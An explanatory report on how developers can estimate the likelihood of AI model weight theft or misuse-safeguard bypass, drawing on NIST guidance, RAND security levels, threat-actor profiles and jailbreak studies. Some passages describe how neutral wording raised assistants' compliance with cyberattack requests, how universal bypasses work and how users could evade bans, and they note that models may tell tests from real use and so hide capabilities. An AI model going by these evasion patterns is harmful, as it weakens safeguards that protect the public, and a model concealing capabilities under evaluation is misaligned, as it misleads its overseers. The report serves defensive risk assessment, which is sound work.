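# Estimating how likely attackers are to steal AI model weights or defeat misuse safeguards

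## Why a capability evaluation does not measure the whole risk

An AI model that helps a chemist or a network administrator with ordinary work can also help someone who wants to cause serious harm, so developers and government institutes test powerful models for skills that would be useful in an attack, such as exploiting software flaws or working with dangerous pathogens. These tests measure what a model could help a malicious person do, but not whether that person could get the help. That depends on how well the developer guards its computers and how well the public service resists misuse. Risk managers therefore estimate how likely attackers are to steal the model or defeat its safeguards, and combine those estimates with the test results.

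### Weights, services, safeguards and tests

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them can use and alter the model without the developer's safeguards.

Customers of most large commercial developers receive the model's answers but never its weights. The model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers reach it through a chat page or an API (an interface between programs). This arrangement, called a deployed service, lets the developer add misuse safeguards, which are measures to stop harmful use. Refusal training makes the model decline certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers, block what looks dangerous, and staff can ban accounts. A safeguard bypass, often called a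 jailbreak, occurs when a user gets the service to give help that the safeguards should block.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform tasks that would help cause serious harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods: automated tests, red-teaming by experts (who probe the model as an adversary would), and trials that measure how well people perform with a model's help. The VCT, an automated test in virology, has 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about laboratory know-how. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they capture little of the back-and-forth a real attacker would have with a model.

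Evaluators often test a pre-mitigation model, which has its safeguards removed or switched off. If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have answered, and a new bypass might produce the answer next month. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give another reason in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. An evaluation can support a claim about misuse only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous skills, and a model without safety training gives evaluators an advantage that attackers may lack. In October 2026, such models were still common enough that the US cybersecurity agency CISA aimed new guidance on incidents during training and testing particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary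 SI incident practices*; "SI" stands for super intelligence).

A pre-mitigation score, then, describes an attacker who has already got past every barrier.

### Two routes to the capability

An attacker can get past the barriers by breaking in or by misusing an ordinary account. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two. Unauthorized access, which includes weight theft, is generally "an intrusion or breach of an information system or asset" that the intruder has no right to enter. Unauthorized use, which includes safeguard bypass, is the misuse of technical access that someone holds legitimately, for instance by jailbreaking a model or violating its terms of service.

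NIST treats malicious insiders under unauthorized access, even though they start with legitimate access. Weight theft includes cases where an engineer who has permission to work with the weights copies them to a private drive. Besides weight theft, the glossary definition of unauthorized access covers stealing other information that would help someone recreate the model, and breaking in to run the model without copying it.

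The document, numbered AI 800-1, is voluntary and apparently still a draft. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the first version dates from July 2024 and the second from January 2025, with comments open until 15 March 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote the document, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, the centre's online news list included the second draft but no final version, so it is unclear whether NIST still plans to finish the document.

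Companies make a similar distinction. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has "Safety Measures" to stop people from getting dangerous capabilities out of a deployed model and "Security Measures" to keep intruders away from the weights and guardrails. NIST suggests estimating the chance of a break-in with penetration tests and cybersecurity red teams, and the chance of a safeguard bypass by having a red team try to misuse the model in a realistic deployment.

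Stealing the weights gives an attacker much more than bypassing the safeguards does. After a bypass, the model is still on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch the traffic, repair the weakness and close the account. A thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers and account bans, which are part of the service. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the thief can alter them to undo it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that when developers publish a model's weights, rules about who may have access no longer apply, and nobody can control what goes in or comes out. The same is true of stolen weights, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

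Theft also makes the evaluation itself less informative. Barnett and Thiergart write that if the evaluators' advantage came from using a version of the model that attackers could not get, an attacker who steals the weights is on essentially the same footing as they are. The testers' failure to do something is then much weaker evidence that attackers would fail too. NIST accordingly recommends that a company develop a model whose safety depends on confidentiality only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorized access.

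### From attempt to damage

NIST defines risk as a composite of the probability that a harm occurs and the size of that harm. For misuse of an AI model, the probability is easier to think about in pieces:

attempts → access to the capability → success, given access → damage

Over a given period, some number of people try to use the model for a particular harm. A share of them reach the dangerous capability, by stealing the model's weights or bypassing its safeguards. A share of those people carry out the harm, and each success does a certain amount of damage. Multiplying these four quantities gives the expected damage, which is the system risk, meaning the risk from the model together with its security, safeguards, users and setting.

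Some attackers would succeed without the model, using a search engine and a textbook. A decision about the model should therefore depend on its uplift, which is how much it increases expected harm, or an attacker's chance of success, compared with not having the model.

| Link | What the risk manager needs to know | What a pre-mitigation capability evaluation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How many people would try, and with what resources | Very little, though a more useful model may attract more of them |
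| Access | How likely theft or a bypass is | Nothing, because the testers start with access |
| Success, given access | Whether the attacker can finish every step of the harm | Evidence on the steps where the model helps |
| Damage | How much harm one success does | At most, a hint about the kind of harm |

A capability evaluation covers even the third row only partly. NIST points out that harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. The others may require equipment, materials or a means of distribution, and controls on those materials can matter more than anything the model does.

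An attacker's chance of success once they have access to the model depends on how they got it. Someone who steals the weights can run the model for months without interruption, while someone who bypasses the safeguards may get ten answers before losing their account. The two routes therefore need separate estimates.

In an invented example, a developer called Larkfield tests its newest model with the safeguards off, and the model completes 60 per cent of a set of tasks that involve breaking into company networks. The model would get the same score if only a handful of staff could reach the weights and a skilled red team needed weeks to find a bypass, or if dozens of contractors could copy the weights and a working bypass was circulating on public forums. Attackers would be more likely to steal the weights or defeat the safeguards in the second case, but the score doesn't measure that difference.

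### Reading capability as risk

A manager who takes Larkfield's invented 60 per cent as the level of danger will overstate the risk in the well-guarded company. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics and scored three things separately: what the model knows, how well the service resists repeated attempts by an automated red team, and how usable its answers are once it complies. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted, which a ranking by knowledge alone would not have shown.

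Ranking services by resistance alone would also mislead, because the services that resisted best gave answers that were no less usable when they did comply. Jin and colleagues consider their scores suitable for ranking models but not for measuring absolute risk, because their automated judge gave scores about 18 to 24 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than human experts did. Their study also tests only attacks made through the public service, so even resistance and usability together do not cover the risk of weight theft.

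Capability can overstate risk for reasons unrelated to access. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) examined how ordinary chat assistants might help with cyberattacks. They gave three leading models of 2024 100 requests for help with small technical jobs, based on a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and worded neutrally, as an administrator might word them. GPT-4 complied with 99 per cent of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 93 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 90 per cent. Their answers were correct 52, 55 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively.

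The safeguards stopped almost nothing, and the assistants' help was correct about half the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda were still only moderately concerned, because they also considered how many attackers would adopt the method and what it would let them do. The assistants sped up known techniques a little, but they did not sharply cut the costs of an attack or let one attacker work on many victims at once, and a complete novice still could not carry out an attack from start to finish. In terms of the chain, access was very easy, but limits on the attempts and the damage kept the risk down.

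Lukošiūtė and Swanda also give the example of phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people. Language models write convincing emails, yet phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Writing the email may never have been the hard part, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the tool.

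The verdict of moderate concern is a reasoned judgement about the risk at the time it was made. The test set was small, the grading relied partly on matching strings of text, and nobody counted actual attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected accuracy to rise, and wrote that a much more accurate model with public weights and no safety training might change their view. Their method can still be applied to the models of late 2026, but the "moderate" verdict should not be assumed to hold for them.

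The same experiment shows how a manager can understate risk by assuming that safeguards hold. Suppose Larkfield had tested its finished service only with blunt requests and seen it refuse nearly all of them. On 40 blunt requests from an existing test set, GPT-4 complied 13 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8 per cent, compared with the 99 and 93 per cent above. Wording does not explain the whole gap, because those were different requests. When Lukošiūtė and Swanda stated the malicious purpose behind their own requests, compliance fell only to between 64 and 81 per cent. Some of the compliance is also legitimate, because administrators do need to wipe disks and search files. Even so, Larkfield could infer little from its test about how the service would respond to an attacker who words requests carefully.

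Some release decisions now depend on that assumption. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. Because those tests left open the possibility of danger, the case for release relied on the access link. NIST calls safeguards "often brittle" and the methods for testing them nascent. It suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product, and then estimating the risk that remains.

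### When the estimates are unnecessary

If a model lacks the dangerous capability, the third link is close to zero, so stealing its weights or bypassing its safeguards adds little to the risk of that harm. For this reason, many company policies require stronger protection only above a set level of capability.

It is hard to know that a model lacks a capability. Evaluations show the least a model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that they cannot establish the most it can do. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the memory flaws of one type in a security test. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent on the first try and all of them with repeated tries. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.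 A manager who skips the estimates because of a low score therefore needs a wide margin between that score and the level that would cause worry, and has to test again when the model or the tools around it improve.

Public weights make the estimates unnecessary for the opposite reason: access is close to certain. Anyone can download the model, so nobody needs to steal it, and an attacker blocked by a safeguard on a hosted version can run a private copy instead. The remaining work is to estimate how many attacks people will attempt, how likely those attacks are to succeed and how much damage they would do. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An estimate of theft or bypass for that model would have been useful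 for about eleven days.

When one company publishes a model, it also changes how much risk the theft of a competitor's model would add. NIST asks developers to judge a model against the tools attackers already have, including existing models. Once a public model can do the same harmful tasks equally well, an attacker gains little by stealing a closed one, so an estimate of how likely theft is may hardly matter a few months after it is made.

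## Defining the attacker, the breach and the period

A useful question about whether attackers could get through specifies who attacks, what they must obtain, over what period, and whether the probability refers to one attempt, one attacker or at least one success by anyone. Without these details, the answer tells readers little, because somebody could probably get through with enough time and money, and two people who both answer "unlikely" may have different attackers, kinds of success and lengths of time in mind. A more specific question would be "How likely is it that at least one criminal group will obtain a complete, working copy of the weights within twelve months of release?" Two people who knew all the facts at the end of the twelve months would agree on whether this had happened.

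A theft may go undetected, because a careful thief leaves few traces. The risk manager should therefore write down in advance what evidence would establish that a theft happened, such as a copy appearing online or investigators finding that the files had left the company's network. If no such evidence turns up, the answer is "no known theft", which is a weaker claim than "no theft".

### Chances per attempt and per year

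In an invented case, each attempt to bypass a model's safeguards has a 1 per cent chance of success, and attackers make 100 attempts in a year. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, each fails with probability 0.99 and all 100 fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63

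A 1 per cent chance of success per attempt therefore gives a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the year's 100 attempts succeeds. If 20 attackers made five attempts each, any one attacker would have about a 5 per cent chance of success. All three figures describe the same situation, but a manager who mistook the 1 per cent for the yearly chance of a breach would understate it by a factor of more than 60. Over two years at the same pace, the chance of at least one success would rise to 87 per cent, so a probability is hard to interpret unless the period is stated.

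For theft, the most useful figure is usually the chance of at least one success, because the first thief can pass copies to everyone else. For safeguard bypasses, the expected number of successes (here 100 × 0.01 = 1) is often more useful, because each person who succeeds creates another chance of harm.

Real attempts are seldom independent, because attackers face the same defences and learn from one another. Suppose all 100 attempts use one method from the same forum, and the method has a 1 per cent chance of working. There is then a 1 per cent chance that all 100 succeed and a 99 per cent chance that none does. The expected number of successes is still one, but anyone who used the formula above would overstate how likely a breach is and badly understate how large it could be.

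One attempt can also change the odds that later ones succeed. A failed break-in may prompt the developer to fix a weakness, while a successful bypass may spread. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how an imaginary developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. Their risk model assumes that attempts are independent and that a fixed number of them are spread evenly over the year, though they acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false. They also warn that people with no harmful purpose may find and share a bypass that malicious users then use.

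One remedy is to estimate the shared event first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a working bypass becoming public during the year. Half of all attempts succeed if it does, and 0.5 per cent succeed if it doesn't. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 45 per cent, which is lower than in the independent case. But the expected number of successes is about 5.5, and five of those come from the case where the bypass becomes public, which a single average rate per attempt would not show.

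### Building a threat profile

These estimates need a description of the attacker. NIST recommends that developers write threat profiles before they train a model, based on the capabilities they expect it to have. Under Practice 1.2 of its draft guidance, a profile identifies the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they must complete to cause harm, how much the model would help with each task, and the resulting harm. Developers can draw on case studies, real data, expert opinion and evidence from similar models already in use.

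Larkfield, the invented developer whose model completed 60 per cent of a set of network break-in tasks, might start one profile with a lone amateur who wants to extort money from a company. The tasks would run from choosing a victim to collecting the payment. The model might help a lot with the technical steps but hardly at all with receiving the money unnoticed. Larkfield would need a second profile for an organised gang, because the gang already has people who can do some of the technical work. NIST makes the same point about automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use in different ways.

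Practice 1.3 turns each profile into a risk assessment by adding an estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST asks developers to consider:

- how many such people may exist, and whether they have the motive, willingness and capacity to act
- which other tools they could already use, so that the estimate covers only the model's uplift
- whether the model would make their activity cheaper, more frequent, larger in scale or more effective
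- what stands in their way, such as limited access to materials, and how well prepared society is to defend itself

It also recommends comparing past assessments with what happened with similar models. Developers can do that only if the original question was specific enough for its answer to turn out right or wrong.

A profile of the harm doesn't describe how the attacker reaches the model. For theft, Practice 3.1 adds the attackers' motivation and sophistication in gaining unauthorized access, and the threat from insiders. It makes sense to include the route in the profile too, since an attacker who could use a stolen model very effectively may have no realistic way of stealing it.

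### Describing the attacker's capacity

Companies often describe attackers too vaguely for anyone to estimate how likely they are to succeed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* collects the descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. Some policies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no particular attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. The policy of Magic, a coding company, is much more specific. One attacker it describes is a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million of computing power.

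For theft, the most widely used scale comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation, in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five categories of what RAND calls operational capacity:

1. Attempts by amateurs
2. Opportunistic attacks by a skilled professional
3. Attacks by organised cybercriminals or by insiders
4. Ordinary operations by institutions with leading hacking skills
5. The highest-priority operations of the very best of those institutions

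The second category, for instance, covers one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. RAND developed the scale in consultation with experts and describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, so an attacker can fall between two of them. The categories apply to operations rather than organisations. For example, the same intelligence agency could belong in the fourth category when stealing a model is routine and in the fifth when it is a top priority. RAND matches the categories to levels of security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same five categories.

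Clymer and colleagues were concerned with safeguards, so they described a much less skilled attacker. Their novice has little or no experience relevant to the harm and less than $30,000, and they treat the term as equivalent to "lone wolf". They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, which excludes someone who asks a chatbot a few alarming questions and loses interest. This definition greatly affects the arithmetic above, because counting every alarming question as an attempt would give far more attempts and a far smaller chance of success for each.

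The 2026 taxonomy is for developers who publish their weights and so cannot correct a mistake after release. It rates an attacker on six attributes, each with four or five tiers. Neither of the other two descriptions covers all six attributes.

| Attribute | Range in the taxonomy | RAND's second category | Novice of Clymer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI models | Typing prompts to extending what is possible | Not covered | Not covered |
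| Knowledge of the harmful field | None to mastery | Proficient in information security | Little or none |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster to an institution | One person | One person |
| Equipment and facilities | Publicly available to large-scale | Personal equipment | Not covered |
| Money | Under $1,000 to over $10 million | Up to $10,000 | Under $30,000 |
| Time | Under a day to over six months | A few weeks | More than two weeks |

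The novice may have three times as much money as RAND's professional and at least as much time, but knows less. A label such as "low-resourced" would not show this difference.

Some of the taxonomy's tiers draw on records of real attacks, so the novice definition can be checked against them. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than about $50,000 in today's money, so a limit of $30,000 is at least the right order of magnitude. The two-week minimum is more doubtful, because one in five of 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates involved ten days of planning or less. Those cases include simple attacks, though, and Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice cannot cause large-scale harm in under two weeks. If a model let a novice do so, their definition would leave out some of the attackers who matter most.

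Assigning tiers still takes judgement. One of the taxonomy's worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology. The profile puts the researcher in the second tier for skill with AI, which means running one's own copy of a model, but it describes someone with minimal experience beyond ordinary chat interfaces, which fits the first tier better. Two assessors could easily disagree about such a person, but because they would give six separate ratings, they could see which ones they disagreed on.

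RAND's scale suits weight theft better than the taxonomy, which rates skill with AI models and knowledge of the harmful field but not the ability to break into a company's servers. According to Google DeepMind's safety policy, as quoted there, the people whom a model would help most with chemical or biological weapons are unlikely to pose much of a theft threat at the level of RAND's third category. That supports assessing novices and capable thieves separately. The two risks are still connected, because a capable thief could sell or publish the weights, giving novices access to them.

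### What makes an attempt likely

These scales describe what attackers can do, but not whether they will try. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to organise the evidence on that question. The name stands for plausibility (whether a given AI system can be used for a given malicious purpose at all), performance (how well it serves that purpose) and observed use (whether people use it that way in practice).

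In plausibility testing, experts mostly try to make the system do the harmful thing, or something close to it, just once. This can happen before release, and a success shows that the threat is technically possible. A failure is less conclusive, so Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, under which a use may still count as plausible if the system falls just short and later improvements could close the gap.

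Performance testing assesses whether the system would be worth an attacker's effort. A tool that works once in fifty tries, is very expensive or does no better than a search engine will attract few users. In a 2023 exercise, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and give instructions for making them. The result impressed policymakers, but the exercise didn't compare the chatbot with other tools such as Google, and follow-up studies that measured the added help gave what Goldstein and Sastry call a "messier picture". In their terms, people mistook evidence of plausibility for evidence of performance.

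Observed use is the most direct evidence of the three. Developers can monitor their own services, journalists and investigators can look for misuse elsewhere, and incident databases can show trends. The aim is to learn who the attackers are, what they use the system for and how often they use it. The answers may contradict the original profile. For example, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

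Records of observed use miss much malicious use, and the undetected cases may differ from the detected ones. They also describe past systems, and people who had no use for an older model may want a newer one. A developer that has seen no misuse should therefore lower its estimate of the number of attempts only to the extent that its monitoring would have detected them.

Goldstein and Sastry give no formula for turning the three kinds of evidence into a probability. Their framework covers only malicious uses that someone has thought of, and it deals mainly with people using AI systems rather than systems acting on their own. They also set safeguards aside, but a manager can ask the same three questions about a bypass: whether any tester has got through, how long it takes and how reliably it works, and whether account records or public forums contain evidence of people doing it. For stolen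 weights, the third question is the hardest to answer because a successful thief has good reason to hide the theft.

### What counts as a breach

In the weakest form of defeat, an attacker gets one harmful answer from the model. Even this needs a definition, because an answer can be partly useful. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, meaning no help, to 1, meaning as much help as the model would give without safeguards. A manager who wants a yes-or-no question has to choose a threshold on that scale.

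A universal bypass is much more serious, because a user who has one no longer needs to find a new trick for every request. Clymer and colleagues define it as an automatic method, or one a person can apply with trivial effort, that turns a question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would.

A user who finds a universal bypass may still get caught. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer suspends accounts that make repeated suspicious requests, bans them if the requests continue, and checks identities to make it harder for banned users to return. Finding a universal bypass is therefore different from sustaining use without a ban. Someone might sustain use without a universal bypass by finding a different wording for each request and staying below the threshold for suspicion.

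For theft, a partial leak can mean several things. A thief might get only some of the files, or get weights that the thief cannot run. A developer might also lose what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. These can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. They could help a rival build a similar model, but the rival would still need the data and computing power to train it. A manager should record a leak of these techniques but not count it as weight theft.

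A full usable copy means all the weights plus what is needed to run them, which RAND lists as only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into). Neither is much of an obstacle. RAND put the computing cost in 2024 at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. It considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because the architecture contains much less information and many more people need to know it. A thief might also be able to infer the architecture from the weights. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a capable group that steals all the weights can use them.

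The threat profile determines which of these grades matters. When the harm requires hundreds of answers over several weeks, one harmful answer is a warning sign, and the breach to estimate is sustained use. But a single answer is already the breach if it could supply the missing step. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of argument is difficult to make when a small number of requests can cause significant harm.

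### Larkfield's two questions

In this entirely invented case, Larkfield keeps its model closed and offers it only as a deployed service. Its question covers the twelve months from the day of release. The harm is an attack on a company network that costs the victims at least $10 million.

The first threat profile covers novices as Clymer and colleagues define them. These novices have no realistic means of stealing the weights, so they can only attack the safeguards. Larkfield believes they would need the model's help at many steps, so one harmful answer wouldn't be enough. Larkfield asks, "For each novice who spends more than two weeks on such an attack, how likely is it that the novice gets past the safeguards and keeps getting useful answers, without a lasting ban, for as long as the attack requires?" The answer is a probability per attempt, so Larkfield will need a separate estimate of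 how many attempts to expect.

The second profile covers organised groups with roughly the capacity of RAND's third category. They may break in from outside or recruit an employee. For this profile, Larkfield asks, "How likely is it that at least one such group obtains a full usable copy of the weights during the twelve months?" The answer is a single probability covering all the groups over the whole year.

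These questions leave some risks out. A thief could take the weights before the release date. State agencies would need their own profile, and an organised group might find it easier to bypass the safeguards than to steal the weights. The two questions are also connected, because if a group steals the weights and publishes them, the novices no longer need to bypass the safeguards.

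## Estimating the probability that model weights are stolen

The likelihood of weight theft depends on how many serious attempts attackers make and how often an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of successful thefts a year, written λ (lambda). If thefts happen at a constant rate and independently of one another, the chance of at least one theft in t years is:

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

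The term exp(−λt) is the chance of no theft. It comes from dividing the period into many short intervals, each with the same tiny chance of a theft, and multiplying together the chances of no theft in each interval.

Larkfield wants to know how likely organised criminal groups are to steal its model weights in the twelve months after release. Suppose, with invented inputs, that it expects two serious campaigns a year and gives each a 3 per cent chance of success. It then adds 0.01 expected thefts a year to account for employees whom a group recruits.

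λ = 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07

P = 1 − exp(−0.07) ≈ 6.8 per cent

The 3 per cent figure is the weakest of these inputs, because nobody has observed enough campaigns against Larkfield to measure how often they succeed. Changing that figure alone changes the answer substantially.

| Invented chance that one campaign succeeds | λ | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 3.0% |
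| 3% | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| 15% | 0.31 | 26.7% |

If Larkfield's staff found all three values equally plausible, their best single answer would be the average of the last column, about 12 per cent, nearly double the middle estimate. Larkfield therefore needs evidence to narrow the range.

### Evidence from inside the company

Practice 3.1 of NIST's draft guidance works as a checklist for developers. They should consider the attackers and insiders in their threat profile, how well they comply with established security standards, and how hard it is for red teams and penetration testers (people hired to try to break in) to get past their defences. They should also keep a written summary of this evidence.

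NIST's suggested standards include its own SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. A developer's list of controls shows which routes to the weights it has tried to close. For example, a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights makes theft harder for a single dishonest engineer. The list doesn't show whether the software enforces the rule or whether staff approve each other's requests without reading them. An outside auditor can check both, but only for the controls on the list, and attackers may find a route that those controls don't cover. RAND notes that severe breaches have hit organisations that invested heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

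Penetration tests come closest to measuring the chance that a campaign succeeds. If the testers reach the weights, the developer learns that a route was open and how long it took to find. Failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose Larkfield hires five teams and all five fail. Even if each team had a 45 per cent chance of success, five failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. To rule out a success rate above 3 per cent with the same confidence, Larkfield would need 99 failures in a row.

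Those teams would also have to be as capable as the real attackers. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, reproduces the resources that RAND assigns to each category of attack. An operation in the third category, which covers criminal syndicates, can have about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. Few companies would pay for 99 tests on that scale. RAND suggests making up for the testers' shorter time by giving an elite outside team substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to test what an insider could do. Even so, penetration tests can show that an attack's chance of success is high, but not that it is as low as 3 per cent.

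### Insiders

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some said the weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Dean cites a January 2025 poll of about ten participants in a security forecasting session. They estimated a 51 per cent chance that at least one of 200 top AI researchers on a US government project would be a foreign spy or under coercion, even if the project selected its staff to avoid this. If every researcher is equally likely to be compromised, independently of the others, each has a roughly 0.36 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance of at least one compromised person would then be about 10 per cent in a group of 30 and 97 per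 cent in a group of 1,000. The larger group is realistic, because Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees of the leading US companies worked with model weights in their daily research at the end of 2024.

Larkfield can use these figures to check its invented rate of 0.01 insider thefts a year. If 30 people have access and there is a 10 per cent chance that one of them is compromised, a rate of 0.01 implies that the compromised person has about a one in ten chance of getting a copy out during the year. That could be reasonable if two people must approve each copy, but it looks far too low if any engineer can copy the files unobserved. The check is rough because very few people answered the poll, and it asked about foreign states, which have more means of recruiting or coercing staff than a criminal group.

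### Intelligence on attackers

A developer can inspect its own defences, but it has little direct information about how many groups are planning to attack it. RAND gives some idea of the scale of state hacking. The leading institutions in its fourth category can run more than 100 standard operations a year, and US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Those operations had targets of every kind, so they are weak evidence of how many would be aimed at one AI company.

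Governments know more about the threat than AI companies do. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, argues that AI companies need access to classified threat assessments. Until a company has that access, its figure for the number of campaigns is mostly a judgement and should go through the same structured process as any other expert estimate.

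RAND warns that judging the threat by the price of an attack can mislead when the attacker is a state. Security staff sometimes estimate the threat this way, reasoning that few people will spend $500,000 on a single software flaw. But a state agency may already own the flaw and the equipment, and it can use them many times, so one more operation costs it much less than the full price.

### What RAND's security levels mean

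Because measurements leave so much uncertain, developers and their critics often describe security by level. RAND defines five security levels, one for each of its categories of attack.

| Level | Operations the system should stop | Resources of such an operation | RAND's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Up to $1,000 and several days | "can likely thwart" |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Up to $10,000 and several weeks | "can likely thwart most" |
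| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people | "can likely thwart" |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people | "can likely thwart most" |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

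RAND drew on published sources and interviews with 32 experts to build the levels. It listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways of getting closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Some involve flaws in software or stolen login details, and others suppliers, physical entry to a building or pressure on employees. The experts scored how feasible each vector is for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker categories of attacker but higher for states.

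RAND used these scores to decide which protective measures belong at which level. A measure against an attack vector first appears at the lowest level where the attackers could feasibly use that vector, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below. Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight. Level 2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve with the technology then available.

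A security level shows which attackers a company has prepared for, but not how probable a theft is. RAND doesn't put a number on "likely" or specify a time period or number of attempts. Its list of measures for each level is also an estimate of the minimum needed, and the experts agreed much less about the higher levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

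Dean defines each level numerically, as a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an attempt by the corresponding attackers to steal the weights in under two months. A company that only just meets the standard for level 3 therefore has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in each such attempt. If syndicates made six independent attempts in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 26 per cent. The invented figure of 3 per cent per campaign for Larkfield corresponds to security somewhat better than Dean's minimum for level 3.

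The feasibility scores can't be used as the missing probabilities either. Each score is for the most capable attacker in a category against an average technology company with only level 1 security. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker never obtains them. RAND describes the scores as a rough average of opinion and notes that they understate the chance of theft when many attackers try.

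### Which levels developers have reached

Most information about particular companies comes from outside estimates, unnamed sources and the companies' own admissions. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, mainly because so many employees could work with the weights, and thought Google might be at level 3.

By late 2026, security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to the Financial Times. The story relies on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it independently, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta reports that Rosen, who has studied the companies' security practices, told the Financial Times they were "not even fully" at level 3. Neither Gupta nor Daily Sabah names the reviewers or describes what they tested, so a risk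 manager can't tell whether the reviewers tried to break in or only compared the companies' controls with RAND's list.

According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it did not believe any leading AI developer had reached the required level of security. The admission is fairly credible because a company has little to gain from understating its security, but it doesn't show how likely a theft is.

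Participants in an expert discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) thought that many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up. RAND, in its 2026 work on protecting algorithmic insights, writes that most leading developers might already have the measures for the lower security levels, since these are close to ordinary good practice in the industry. Both assessments could be right, because ordinary good practice covers only the lower levels.

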